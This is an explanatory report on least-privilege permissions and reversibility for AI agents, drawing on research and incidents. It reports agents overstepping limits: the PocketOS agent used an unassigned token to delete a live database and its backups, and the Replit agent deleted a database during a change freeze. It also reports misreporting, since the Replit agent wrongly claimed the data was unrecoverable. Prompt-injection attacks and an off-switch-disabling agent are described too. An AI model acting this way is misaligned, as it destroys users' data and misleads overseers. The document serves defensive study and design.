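One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel counts message exchange as influence in both directions because even a reply can contain planted instructions. The strength of the link is the largest blast radius between what one agent can write and what the other can read or, if they exchange messages, between any of their actions. The organisation chooses a threshold, and links that reach it form the influence graph. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach through the graph.

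A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No two actions within an agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a limit set by the organisation.
- The organisation has explicitly allowed every link in the influence graph.
- No pair of agents meets the theory's definition of collusion.

"Collusion" here can be unintentional. It covers any pair of agents in which one can approve the other's access and at least one influences the other. It also covers influence that connects areas the organisation has decided to keep apart.

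Parisel's example is a fictional firm with ten agents. One asks for a resource to be released, and another decides whether to release it, using evidence that the first agent writes. Each has a blast radius of about 0.22, well below its limit of 0.5, so a review of either agent alone would find nothing wrong. The pair fails because the requester can influence a decision about its own access. The accounts office would have the same problem if a second agent approved payments by reading the first agent's notes.

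Parisel also proves that if a review finds collusion, a stricter review with a lower threshold or more agents will find it too. The check is feasible because, for 20 agents with 50 actions each, it compares at most 950,000 pairs of actions to find the links, which a computer can do quickly. Its feasibility does not contradict the 1976 result, because Parisel treats permissions as fixed while the check runs.

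The theory makes the worst-case assumptions that agents might cooperate, that an attacker might control them, and that any influence between agents could let one do everything another can. It also assumes that the organisation has described its resources, approvals and boundaries correctly. It does not account for the order or timing of actions. Parisel did not test it on a real organisation and leaves checking the accuracy of its warnings to future work.

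The blast radius also omits a risk that matters for the accounts office: it measures distance within an organisation and, as Parisel acknowledges, does not cover financial loss. Reading a file and deleting it have a distance of zero because they concern the same resource. In the fictional firm, two resources belonging to one team can be at most 1/64 apart, far below the limit of 0.5. Supplier records and payments would normally belong to the same team, so this measure would not flag the combination of permissions that lets the agent pay anyone. Parisel's separate check for agents that can approve their own access might catch it, but only if someone has recorded that editing a supplier's details enables a payment.

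### The PocketOS deletion

Parisel's method starts with the actions an organisation has assigned to each agent. But the agent that deleted the live database of PocketOS, the car-rental software company, in April 2026 used a credential nobody had assigned to it for the task.

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. By his account, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that he had no idea it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds.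 It removed the live database and the backups stored on the same volume, leaving Crane with a backup that was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April.

Railway's own account supports the main points. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found the token on the user's machine, and that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's systems carried out the agent's request as they would for any program with a valid token. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but deletions through the company's programming interface were immediate.

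The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Most of the token types he lists differ in how much of an account they cover, not in which actions they allow. It is therefore unclear whether a narrower token could have allowed changes to web domains without also allowing deletion of the database.

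In the reach graph for this incident, one arrow leads from a file on the user's machine to the token, another from the token to the whole account, and two more from the account to the live database and its backups. Someone who followed the first step of the method and searched the agent's files for credentials would have found the token. They would still have missed the danger if they had just labelled it "web domains", which is why the second step is to check what the service accepts.

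When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted, and Live Science notes that such systems can also adapt their answers to please the user. The deletion is much better evidence of what the agent could reach. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, according to Crane, but the token worked whether or not the agent followed them.

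More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings, and he was helping to reconstruct the records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

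Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another location, and that the deletion made them look unavailable to the customer. Crane's first account therefore matched what he could see but overstated what the agent had destroyed. In a reach graph, a backup is safe from the agent only if none of the agent's credentials leads to it, and at least one led to PocketOS's own backups.

PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery in advance. A Railway employee told another customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, in a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

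In 2026, AI laboratories also found that agents they were testing had reached real systems because people had set up the test environments incorrectly. An environment that looks closed in its design documents may still have a working connection to the outside.

The accounts office should therefore check its graph against its systems. Someone can log in with the agent's account, search for passwords and tokens, and ask the bank and the software vendor what each one allows. If they find the clerk's note in the shared folder, the clerk should delete it and also change the password, because the agent's logs may already contain a copy.

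## How can its permissions be cut to what the task needs?

Once the office knows what its agent can reach, it can withdraw the permissions the agent doesn't need and narrow the ones it does. It can narrow them at five levels:

| Level | What the office limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the model can see | The agent has "send payment" but not "edit supplier" |
| Calls | When the agent may use a tool | It must look up an invoice before paying it |
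| Arguments | Which details a call may contain | The account number must be on an approved list |
| Data | How much information a tool returns | The ledger returns one invoice, not all 500 |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A helper that reads suppliers' emails can't pay anyone |

Removing a tool is the simplest way to cut an agent's permissions, and some systems do nothing more. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common agent frameworks, by default, treat showing a model a tool as authorising its use. In such a framework, an agent that can see a "send payment" tool can pay anyone any amount. Surapani and colleagues want software to check each tool call as it happens, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

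A check on the call can depend on what the agent has already done. *AgentCap* (2026) describes rules that require an agent to gather certain information before it may change anything. The rules also mark which arguments are sensitive and which sources are untrusted, so the check doesn't depend on recognising the wording of an attack.

A tool call's arguments need their own check because an agent can call the right tool with the wrong details. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes an agent that needs to look something up for its user, then copies a recipient or account number from the text it finds into its next call, which doesn't serve the user's goal.

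Data-level permissions are easy to neglect because reading seems harmless. In Noyan's test of permissions inferred from office tasks, one permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the risk left by unneeded grants. It covered both harmless and confidential records, so Noyan suggests splitting it by sensitivity.

An agent may start other agents to do part of its work. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an alternative in which a planning agent issues a separate, limited permission to each specialist agent.

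### Credentials that expire

A permission can also be limited in time. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to carry a change from one file into another. It needs the second file for only one step, but a fixed list of allowed files would leave that file accessible for the whole run. The paper's software, Portico, grants access to the file when the step begins and revokes it when the step ends. The agent can request only access that the task's rules already provide for.

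Some services offer credentials that can be limited to what a task needs. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a GitHub app can issue tokens that last one hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. Noyan recommends creating an agent for a single task, giving it only that task's credentials, and deleting both when the task ends.

Expiry is good protection against forgotten credentials. If the PocketOS token had expired after Jeremy Crane finished changing his web domains, the agent could still have found it but could not have used it.

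An expiry time limits a fast agent much less. With a one-hour token, the invoice agent could send 1,200 payments, more than two months' worth. The office therefore needs to restrict what each payment can contain as well as how long the permission lasts.

### A rule for the invoice agent

Suppose the payment software applies this rule to every "send payment" call:

1. The payee and account number must match an entry on the approved supplier list.
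2. The amount must be no more than that of the matching invoice in the ledger.
3. The call must arrive before 6 p.m. on the day the clerk issues the permission.

If any condition fails, or if the software can't check it, the payment does not go out and the invoice goes to the clerk.

On Tuesday at 9 a.m., the clerk issues the day's permission. At 10:15 the agent asks to pay the stationery supplier €1,480 for invoice 2291. The software finds the supplier and account number on the list, finds invoice 2291 in the ledger for €1,480, and checks the time. All three conditions hold, so it sends the payment.

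A minute later the agent reads an invoice for €900 from the office's cleaning company. The PDF includes a notice that the company has changed banks, and the agent puts the new account number in its call. The amount matches the ledger and the permission is still valid, but the account number is not on the list, so the software refuses the call without contacting the bank.

The software doesn't have to work out whether the line in the PDF is fraudulent. If it is, the refusal saves €900. If the cleaning company really has changed banks, the refusal is a false positive, and the clerk has to make a phone call.

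The rule is only as reliable as the records it uses, so the agent must not be able to edit the approved list, and the amounts need similar protection. If the agent copies amounts from PDFs into the ledger, the second condition compares its payment with its own reading of the invoice. The clerk could confirm the amounts when approving invoices, but this would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

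The rule would still allow two payments of €1,480 for invoice 2291, so the office needs to keep its separate limit of one payment per invoice number. It would also allow payment of a disputed invoice from an approved supplier, unless the ledger marks the dispute and the software checks for the mark.

### Rules in code and permissions inferred by a model

The clerk can write a rule like this by hand because the agent's task hardly changes. An agent with more varied work needs permissions for tasks nobody has described in advance, and a model could infer those permissions from the request. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) distinguish between deriving permissions and enforcing them. A model can therefore propose the permissions while ordinary code enforces them.

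Progent and MiniScope both enforce permissions with ordinary code, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer, and an attacker can't change that answer through persuasion. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) explains that Progent expresses permissions as rules about tools and their arguments, and checks every call against them. The rule for the invoice agent would fit this pattern. MiniScope reduces the work of writing such rules by deriving a hierarchy of permissions automatically. According to Michael and Roesner, it then uses mathematical optimisation to find the smallest set of permissions that covers the task.

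Models are less dependable at working out what a task needs. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026), Yan, Weng and colleagues gave models a task and a computer environment and asked which files the agent should be able to read, write or run. The test had 120 tasks, with human-reviewed permissions and programs that checked whether the task and various attacks would succeed.

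Frontier models often left out permissions the task required and granted others that were unnecessary or sensitive. Making the models more cautious would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. More reasoning didn't help either, because it made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Results improved when a model first simulated the task to list every permission it might need, then reviewed each one. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful against every model tested.

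Noyan's evaluation shows how much an imperfect model can still contribute. It gave each of the 15 permissions a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31 points. It then measured how many points different limits removed, on average, from an agent that would otherwise hold every permission:

| Limit | Points removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for the user's department | 8.65 | 27.9% |
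| Permissions inferred from the task | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% |

Fitting permissions to the task removed about three times as much risk as fitting them to the department. But the score also improves when a permission the task needs is removed, and with both limits in place, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. All the tasks were legitimate, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who could change the task description might get the model to grant more permissions.

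Combining code with a model's judgment may work better than using either alone. When Noyan replaced the model's decision about external email with a fixed list, the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%, and the model's precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940. In *MetaPermit*, a model answers five questions about a tool call, such as whether the tool is necessary and whether the arguments fit the user's goal, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. The rules are predictable, but the model can still answer the questions incorrectly.

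Code can be wrong as well, usually because its author didn't think of something. Zabolotnii tested coded checks on file changes proposed by a coding agent, using 124 cases written by another company's model, which had not seen the checks. The checks allowed 35 of the 79 faulty changes. Many of these faults were outside the checks' scope, but among the 62 faults within it, the checks allowed 16. Zabolotnii traces the failures to missing detectors, which combining the checks' results differently cannot replace. The cases were synthetic, and each represented a different kind of fault, so the figures do not predict how often such checks would fail in practice.

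For the invoice agent, these results favour a short rule that a person writes and code enforces. The agent's task is the same every day, and inferring its permissions would add errors without saving much work. A general office assistant is a harder case, since nobody could write a rule for every request it might receive.

### Permissions that stretch and shrink

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise called elastic least privilege for agents whose needs change during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires and uses part of a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

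The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where each w is the power of a borrowed permission. In their example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and changing settings 9. The factor h starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, in this case untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. It is 1.5 if the agent has had one of the three since its session began and 3 if it has had two. The software refuses the third at any price.

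Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated coding agent whose budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. To fix a failed build, the agent first borrows permission to read the code, then permission to write for six minutes, which uses 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used (1 + 3) × 3 × 20 = 240 units.

They also simulate an attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository a minute, and the charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gets access to eight repositories, but its budget won't cover a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and it loses access to all eight. The ban on the combination stops it from publishing anything. The agent's owner gets one request covering 22 repositories, which should look odd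 during a task to summarise reported problems.

The simulation uses numbers chosen for illustration. It doesn't show whether a real model would choose cheaper permissions if shown the prices, which Parkinson and colleagues list as an open question. Either way, the budget limits the agent's borrowing as long as every credential passes through the system. A stray token like the one at PocketOS would bypass the system.

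They also note that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can leak a secret in seconds. An action that nobody can undo should be forbidden or need approval each time. The invoice agent can send a payment in three seconds, so the office would learn little from a budget counted in minutes. The agent's limit of €40,000 a day is a more useful budget.

The ban on combinations would affect the office more. Its agent reads text from outsiders, sees suppliers' bank details and sends money, which is the forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues would require either an exception for each use or a trusted step that cleans the information before a separate session uses it. The office could have one session read invoices and prepare ledger entries, and another pay the entries the clerk has approved.

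### Written rules and enforced rules

Many teams write an agent's limits in a file for it to read. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, a filter outside the agent that blocks forbidden requests. The file contained 278 words of rules on matters such as money, passwords and data access. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts.

Three coding agents each faced four kinds of boundary: a service that refused them but had a forbidden alternative, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction, and a recommendation to install a made-up software package. The agents worked with no file, with the rules file plus a rule about the boundary, or with a neutral file of similar length. Each combination of boundary and file had 15 runs.

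Agents rarely tried to cross a boundary. They made forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate. In three of those runs the agent had no file, and in two it had the rules. All five runs used the same agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Without a gate, agents with the neutral file crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Counting unsuccessful attempts as well, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of the 45 ungated runs that involved a service.

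Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with no file and with the rules file always took place behind the gate at three of the four boundaries. The experiment therefore can't show whether the file would have stopped agents without a gate. There is one hint that it might help. In all five runs without a file at the destructive shortcut, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the rules file, no found token reached the service, although the agent did try to use one and the gate blocked it.

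Every run behind the 7% rate was designed to tempt the agent. If one in a hundred invoices tempted the office's agent in a similar way, and it gave in 7% of the time, it would make about one forbidden payment every three months. Dhuri's agents usually had some sign that they should stop, such as a refusal or a note saying "do not use". The rate could be much higher where nobody has stated the boundary, as it was in Ji and colleagues' tests of vague instructions.

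The rules file also unexpectedly lowered one agent's score. One rule told agents to require a unique code with certain requests, so that repeating a request would not repeat its effect. Codex CLI applied this rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents in that part of the study changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the rule was defensible, so the file's wording is also a risk.

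A software gate treats every agent the same way, but it can block only what somebody has thought to list. The office could combine a gate with written instructions. An instruction to leave disputed invoices alone may prevent many bad calls, and the payment software can refuse any invoice the ledger marks as disputed.

### What current systems offer

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for their agents. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives predictable results. Twelve systems reduced the user's work, eleven had some formal basis for their rules, and twelve had predictable enforcement. None fully achieved all three, and no one had proved that any of the systems' enforcement code worked correctly.

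Only six of the 21 systems clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. This is a serious gap for an office, where suppliers and staff change. Six systems also lacked a description of the kind of attack or error they were meant to prevent.

The survey included five commercial products that Michael and Roesner tested in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. These usually made it easier to change permissions, but tended either to ask the user repeatedly or to let a model decide with little explanation. For example, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Claude Cowork users could not revoke access to a folder during the session in which they granted it, and the access returned if they reopened that session. ChatGPT's agent mode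 offered no permission settings for its remote browser.

The products may have changed since then, and the researchers could not inspect their internal code. But an office can repeat the test in a few minutes. It can set a permission to "ask", request a harmless action that needs it, and check whether an approval prompt appears. Then it can revoke the permission and try again in both a new session and an old one.

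### How much useful work do narrow permissions block?

The main objection to narrow permissions is that they stop agents from doing legitimate work. The measured rates vary widely with the kind of limit:

| Limit | Legitimate work affected |
|---|---|
| Permissions inferred from the task, within those of the department (Noyan) | 23% of tasks lacked a needed permission |
| Fixed bans on pairs of permissions, applied to a whole department (Noyan) | 6% to 31% of tasks blocked in three departments, none in three others |
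| Coded checks on individual file changes (Zabolotnii) | 2 of 87 harmless changes refused |

Much of the loss in the second row was avoidable. The bans removed a permission whenever a department held both permissions in a forbidden pair, even if the task needed only one. Of the 57 tasks they blocked, 56 never used both. A check made when a permission is used would in principle have allowed those 56, but Noyan did not test such a check.

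Refusals can also waste time if the agent keeps trying. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 computer tasks, under three levels of restriction based on common company settings. Agents that hit the restrictions tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that each refusal should state its reason and any easier alternative, which might help an agent stop or try another approach.

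For the accounts office, the extra work is modest as long as refused payments go to the clerk. If the software wrongly refused 2 in 87 invoices, the clerk would have 11 or 12 extra payments a month, which would take less than half an hour at two minutes each. Even if it wrongly refused 23%, the clerk would handle 115 invoices in just under four hours, compared with nearly 17 hours for all 500. These rates come from other kinds of work, so the office should measure its own by running the rule on past invoices before it lets the agent pay any.

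The objection is stronger for an agent that investigates unfamiliar problems than for one that processes invoices. A missing permission can halt the whole investigation, and nobody may be available to grant it, whereas an invoice can usually wait until the afternoon without harm.

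## Can its actions be undone?

Even with narrow permissions, the invoice agent will sometimes pay the wrong amount or the wrong supplier. This matters less if the office can get the money back. An action is reversible if somebody can undo its effects within a stated time and at a stated cost.

It also matters who bears the burden of a mistake and its correction. If the agent pays the cleaning company twice, the office is short of €900 until the company returns it, and the company's bookkeeper does some of the work of correcting the error. If the agent wrongly withholds a payment for a month, the office can send it in a minute, but the company has already gone a month without its money.

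*POLAR* (2026) gives the definition used in classical AI planning, by which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This leaves out time, cost and who has to act. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes that take more of this into account. Applied to the accounts office, they might look like this:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
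|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up an invoice | Act alone |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved version | Editing a draft payment | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Cancelling a courier for a €10 fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying the wrong supplier | Ask each time |
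| Irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing one supplier's prices to a competitor | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if somebody saved the earlier state in full, the agent's user has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of old account numbers meets the first condition but doesn't recover money already paid out.

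Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on details that aren't in the tool's name. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

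### Five ways to undo an action

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment. Restoring it brings back the old data but removes everything people have added since. If the accounts office restored Monday's ledger on Wednesday, it would lose Tuesday's invoices. Waghmare and Sufi made an unwanted edit to a file, changed a different paragraph to imitate a colleague's later work, and then restored the snapshot. This erased the second change every time. Merging the versions instead removed only the unwanted edit, but if both edits were on the same line, the software left the conflict for a person to resolve. The agent must also be unable to delete the snapshot, which the agent at PocketOS could do.

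A transaction groups several changes to a database so that either all of them take effect or none do. The software can cancel the group until it commits the changes, which makes them final. Waghmare and Sufi found that one database tool committed each change before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. Rolling back a transaction also can't reverse effects outside the database. *Cordon* (2026) therefore separates local changes, which software can roll back, from effects that outsiders can see, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for.

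Soft deletion hides an item but keeps it recoverable for a fixed period, like a recycle bin. It doesn't protect against a wrong edit, and it can't undo what happened while the item was missing. If the agent deletes an unpaid invoice and the clerk restores it three weeks later, the office may still owe a late fee.

A hold keeps an action waiting before it takes effect, so that cancelling it leaves nothing to repair. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested this with a series of steps that ended in an email. In 500 trials something went wrong along the way, such as a failed tool or a timeout, and the email should not have gone out:

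| Method | Wrong emails sent |
|---|---|
| Hold the email until the other steps are final | 0 of 500 |
| Save checkpoints, then return to one and try again | 200 of 500 |
| Send at once and compensate afterwards | 400 of 500 |
| Hold irreversible actions, but with the email mislabelled | 300 of 500 |

Every method tested also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so the hold did not work by blocking everything. But it depended on someone labelling the email correctly. A hold also causes delay, which makes it unsuitable for anything urgent.

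A compensating action, such as a refund, offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Database researchers formalised the idea in 1987 as the saga, which divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. For example, if the software has booked a hotel and the flight booking then fails, it cancels the hotel. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts the saga to AI agents. A refund restores the office's balance but doesn't recover any bank charges or the use of the money in the meantime, and the supplier may refuse to pay it.

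None of these mechanisms can make leaked information secret again. If the agent emails an employee's salary to a supplier, the office can delete its own copy and ask the supplier to do the same, but the supplier still knows the figure. A leaked password is less serious because the office can change it, although this doesn't undo the disclosure of anything an outsider has already read. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible and don't let users of their system lower that rating.

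An agent can disclose data through tools that seem only to read, because a request to a website also sends information to it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could tie to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before changes would have paused 18 of those actions. A rule that also covered requests to unapproved websites after the agent had read data would have paused all 29. It would have added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 in 1,209 harmless runs. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests.

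### How reversible steps add up

Suppose the clerk agrees a discount with a supplier by email and notes it in the ledger. The agent removes the note while tidying the ledger, but the clerk could restore it from the email. A week later the agent deletes old emails, including that one, which the clerk could recover from the bin for 30 days. After that, the office has no evidence of the discount. Each deletion was reversible when the agent made it, but undoing the first depended on an email that the second removed.

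The order in which an agent takes steps can determine whether it causes permanent damage. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which an agent must remove leaked passwords from a code repository and recover colleagues' lost work. The work survives only in old versions that no branch points to, and removing the passwords means discarding old versions. The agent can do both jobs only if it recovers the work first, because removing the passwords first would permanently destroy the work.

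Other people's responses to an action can also remain after the agent undoes it. In an example from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), an agent reserves a room, sends invitations that name it, then abandons that plan and cancels the reservation. The cancellation works, but the guests still have invitations to a room the agent no longer has reserved.

Volume has a similar effect. If recovering one wrong payment takes the clerk an hour of phone calls, recovering 500 would take about three months of full-time work, and some recipients would have spent the money by then. The daily limit therefore also protects the office's ability to correct mistakes. When reviewing a permission, the office should ask what undoing each action relies on and whether the agent can delete it, use it up or let it expire.

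### Relative reachability

Researchers have tried to give agents a general measure of the options they close off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by receiving rewards. They proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent made fewer future states reachable than there would otherwise have been. The penalty is a chosen weight, β, multiplied by

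d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline (for example, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing), and N is the number of possible states. The sum runs over every possible state x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. In the simplest case, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. The "max" means that newly opened options don't cancel out lost ones.

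Take a folder with two files, each of which is either present or deleted. This gives four possible states. With both files present and no way to restore a deleted one, the agent can reach all four:

| What the agent does | States it can still reach | d |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Deletes one file for good | 2 | 0.5 |
| Deletes both for good | 1 | 0.75 |
| Moves both to a bin it can restore them from | 4 | 0 |

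An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It would give the maximum penalty of 1 for deleting one file or both, so it would not discourage an agent that had deleted one from deleting the other. Krakovna and colleagues saw this weakness in a small simulated world where an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. With the older measure, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where the box got stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box movable.

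The choice of baseline caused other problems. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the current state with the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, which would have been irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be broken. They avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and projecting the effects of both forward.

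However, the exact measure requires the agent to work out which states it can reach from each state. If each of the office's 500 invoices is either paid or unpaid, the invoices alone give 2⁵⁰⁰ states, a number with 151 digits. The formula also gives every state equal weight, although the office cares far more about losing €60,000 than about losing a draft.

"Doing nothing" can be a poor baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no additional harm compared with a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for it. In another of their tests, some versions of the penalty led an agent to disable its off switch. Relative reachability is therefore more useful to the office as a way of thinking about lost options than as a number to calculate.

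### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an AI agent told its user that he could not recover a database it had deleted, but he then recovered it. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform whose agent writes software from a user's descriptions. Beatrice Nolan reported for Fortune that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes.

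According to Lemkin's posts, quoted by LatestLY, the agent said that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to The Stack, he also said Replit had backups and a "one-click restore for your entire project state". The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

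The Stack thought the incident was overblown and criticised Lemkin for believing the model about the rollback. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. The criticism is partly fair, but a user who has just lost a database may not know how else to check. Lemkin might have given up or started rebuilding over the recoverable data. An agent that wrongly reported restoring everything could do more harm, because nobody would look for the missing records until they needed them.

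Separating the databases was probably the more important fix, because it prevents the loss even if nobody knows how to reverse it. Restoring an entire project, like restoring any other snapshot, can discard good work done since the backup. Before granting the power, the accounts office should test recovery by having the clerk delete a harmless record, restore it by following the vendor's instructions, and time the restoration.

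### How well agents recover from mistakes

Undo features for agents are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could undo external effects such as payments.

Rollback can help a great deal with changes to an agent's own files. Zhuang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 return to an earlier checkpoint with a note on what had gone wrong. It completed 87.8% of 82 engineering tasks, compared with 62.2% when it could only continue from where it was. When the researchers rewound the agent's working memory but left its files changed, success fell to 43.9%, worse than with no rewind. An incomplete undo can leave an agent acting on wrong assumptions about the current state of its files.

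Rewinding was less effective once an agent was thoroughly stuck. Starting from 50 dead ends, agents recovered 30% of the time with rewind and 8% without it. The system also couldn't reverse anything outside the agent's workspace, including calls to other services. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on faults in running computer systems. It credits an undo-and-retry feature for the success of the agent that repaired the most faults.

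An agent may also make the same payment twice. If a bank carries out a transfer but loses its connection before confirming the payment, an agent that sees only an error may pay again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested each of its workflows with and without this fault. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs, but only 46.7% of the same cases ended correctly with the fault. Simply retrying duplicated an outside effect in 53.3% of trials.

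In a simulated wire transfer, retrying caused a second payment in 35% of trials. Attaching a unique code, which let the receiving service recognise a repeated request, reduced this to zero. But only 3 of the 12 services in the main study recognised such codes. The main study used two small models, although tests with commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. The accounts office should ask whether its bank recognises repeated requests. Its payment software should also mark an invoice as "sending" before it contacts the bank, so that a lost confirmation doesn't make the invoice look unpaid.

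Mohammadi and colleagues combined holds, retries and compensation in one system. When they made tool calls fail at a rate of 30%, the agent finished 57% of its customer-service tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects. With most alternatives, it finished 0% to 7%. Returning to checkpoints reached 53%, but it also sent 40% of the wrong emails in the separate test, so the success rate alone would be of little help to an office choosing between the two methods.

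*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed recovery systems from 2026 and found that none removed the need to deal with effects that had already reached outside services. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that those services accept a label for each task and be able to reverse everything done under that label. Until banks offer something similar, the office has more control over a payment before sending it than afterward.

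### What a delay is worth

Suppose deleting some old files would save an office €200. There is a 5% chance that somebody will need them, in which case the loss would be €10,000. The office could instead make the files unavailable for 30 days before deleting them. The delay would cost €20 and reveal 80% of the cases in which somebody needs the files.

With the hold, there is a 4% chance that the need comes to light, in which case the office keeps the files and gives up the saving. Otherwise it deletes them, which leaves a 1% chance of the large loss:

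| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep the files | €0 |
| Delete now | €200 − 5% × €10,000 = −€300 |
| Hold for 30 days, then decide | 96% × €200 − 1% × €10,000 − €20 = €72 |

Without the hold, the office should keep the files forever. The hold makes deletion worthwhile and would do so at any cost below €92.

The hold is valuable because it shows the office which files it still needs. If the hold revealed less than about 65% of those needs, keeping the files would be better. An office that uses certain files only for its annual accounts would learn almost nothing from hiding them for 30 days in the middle of the year.

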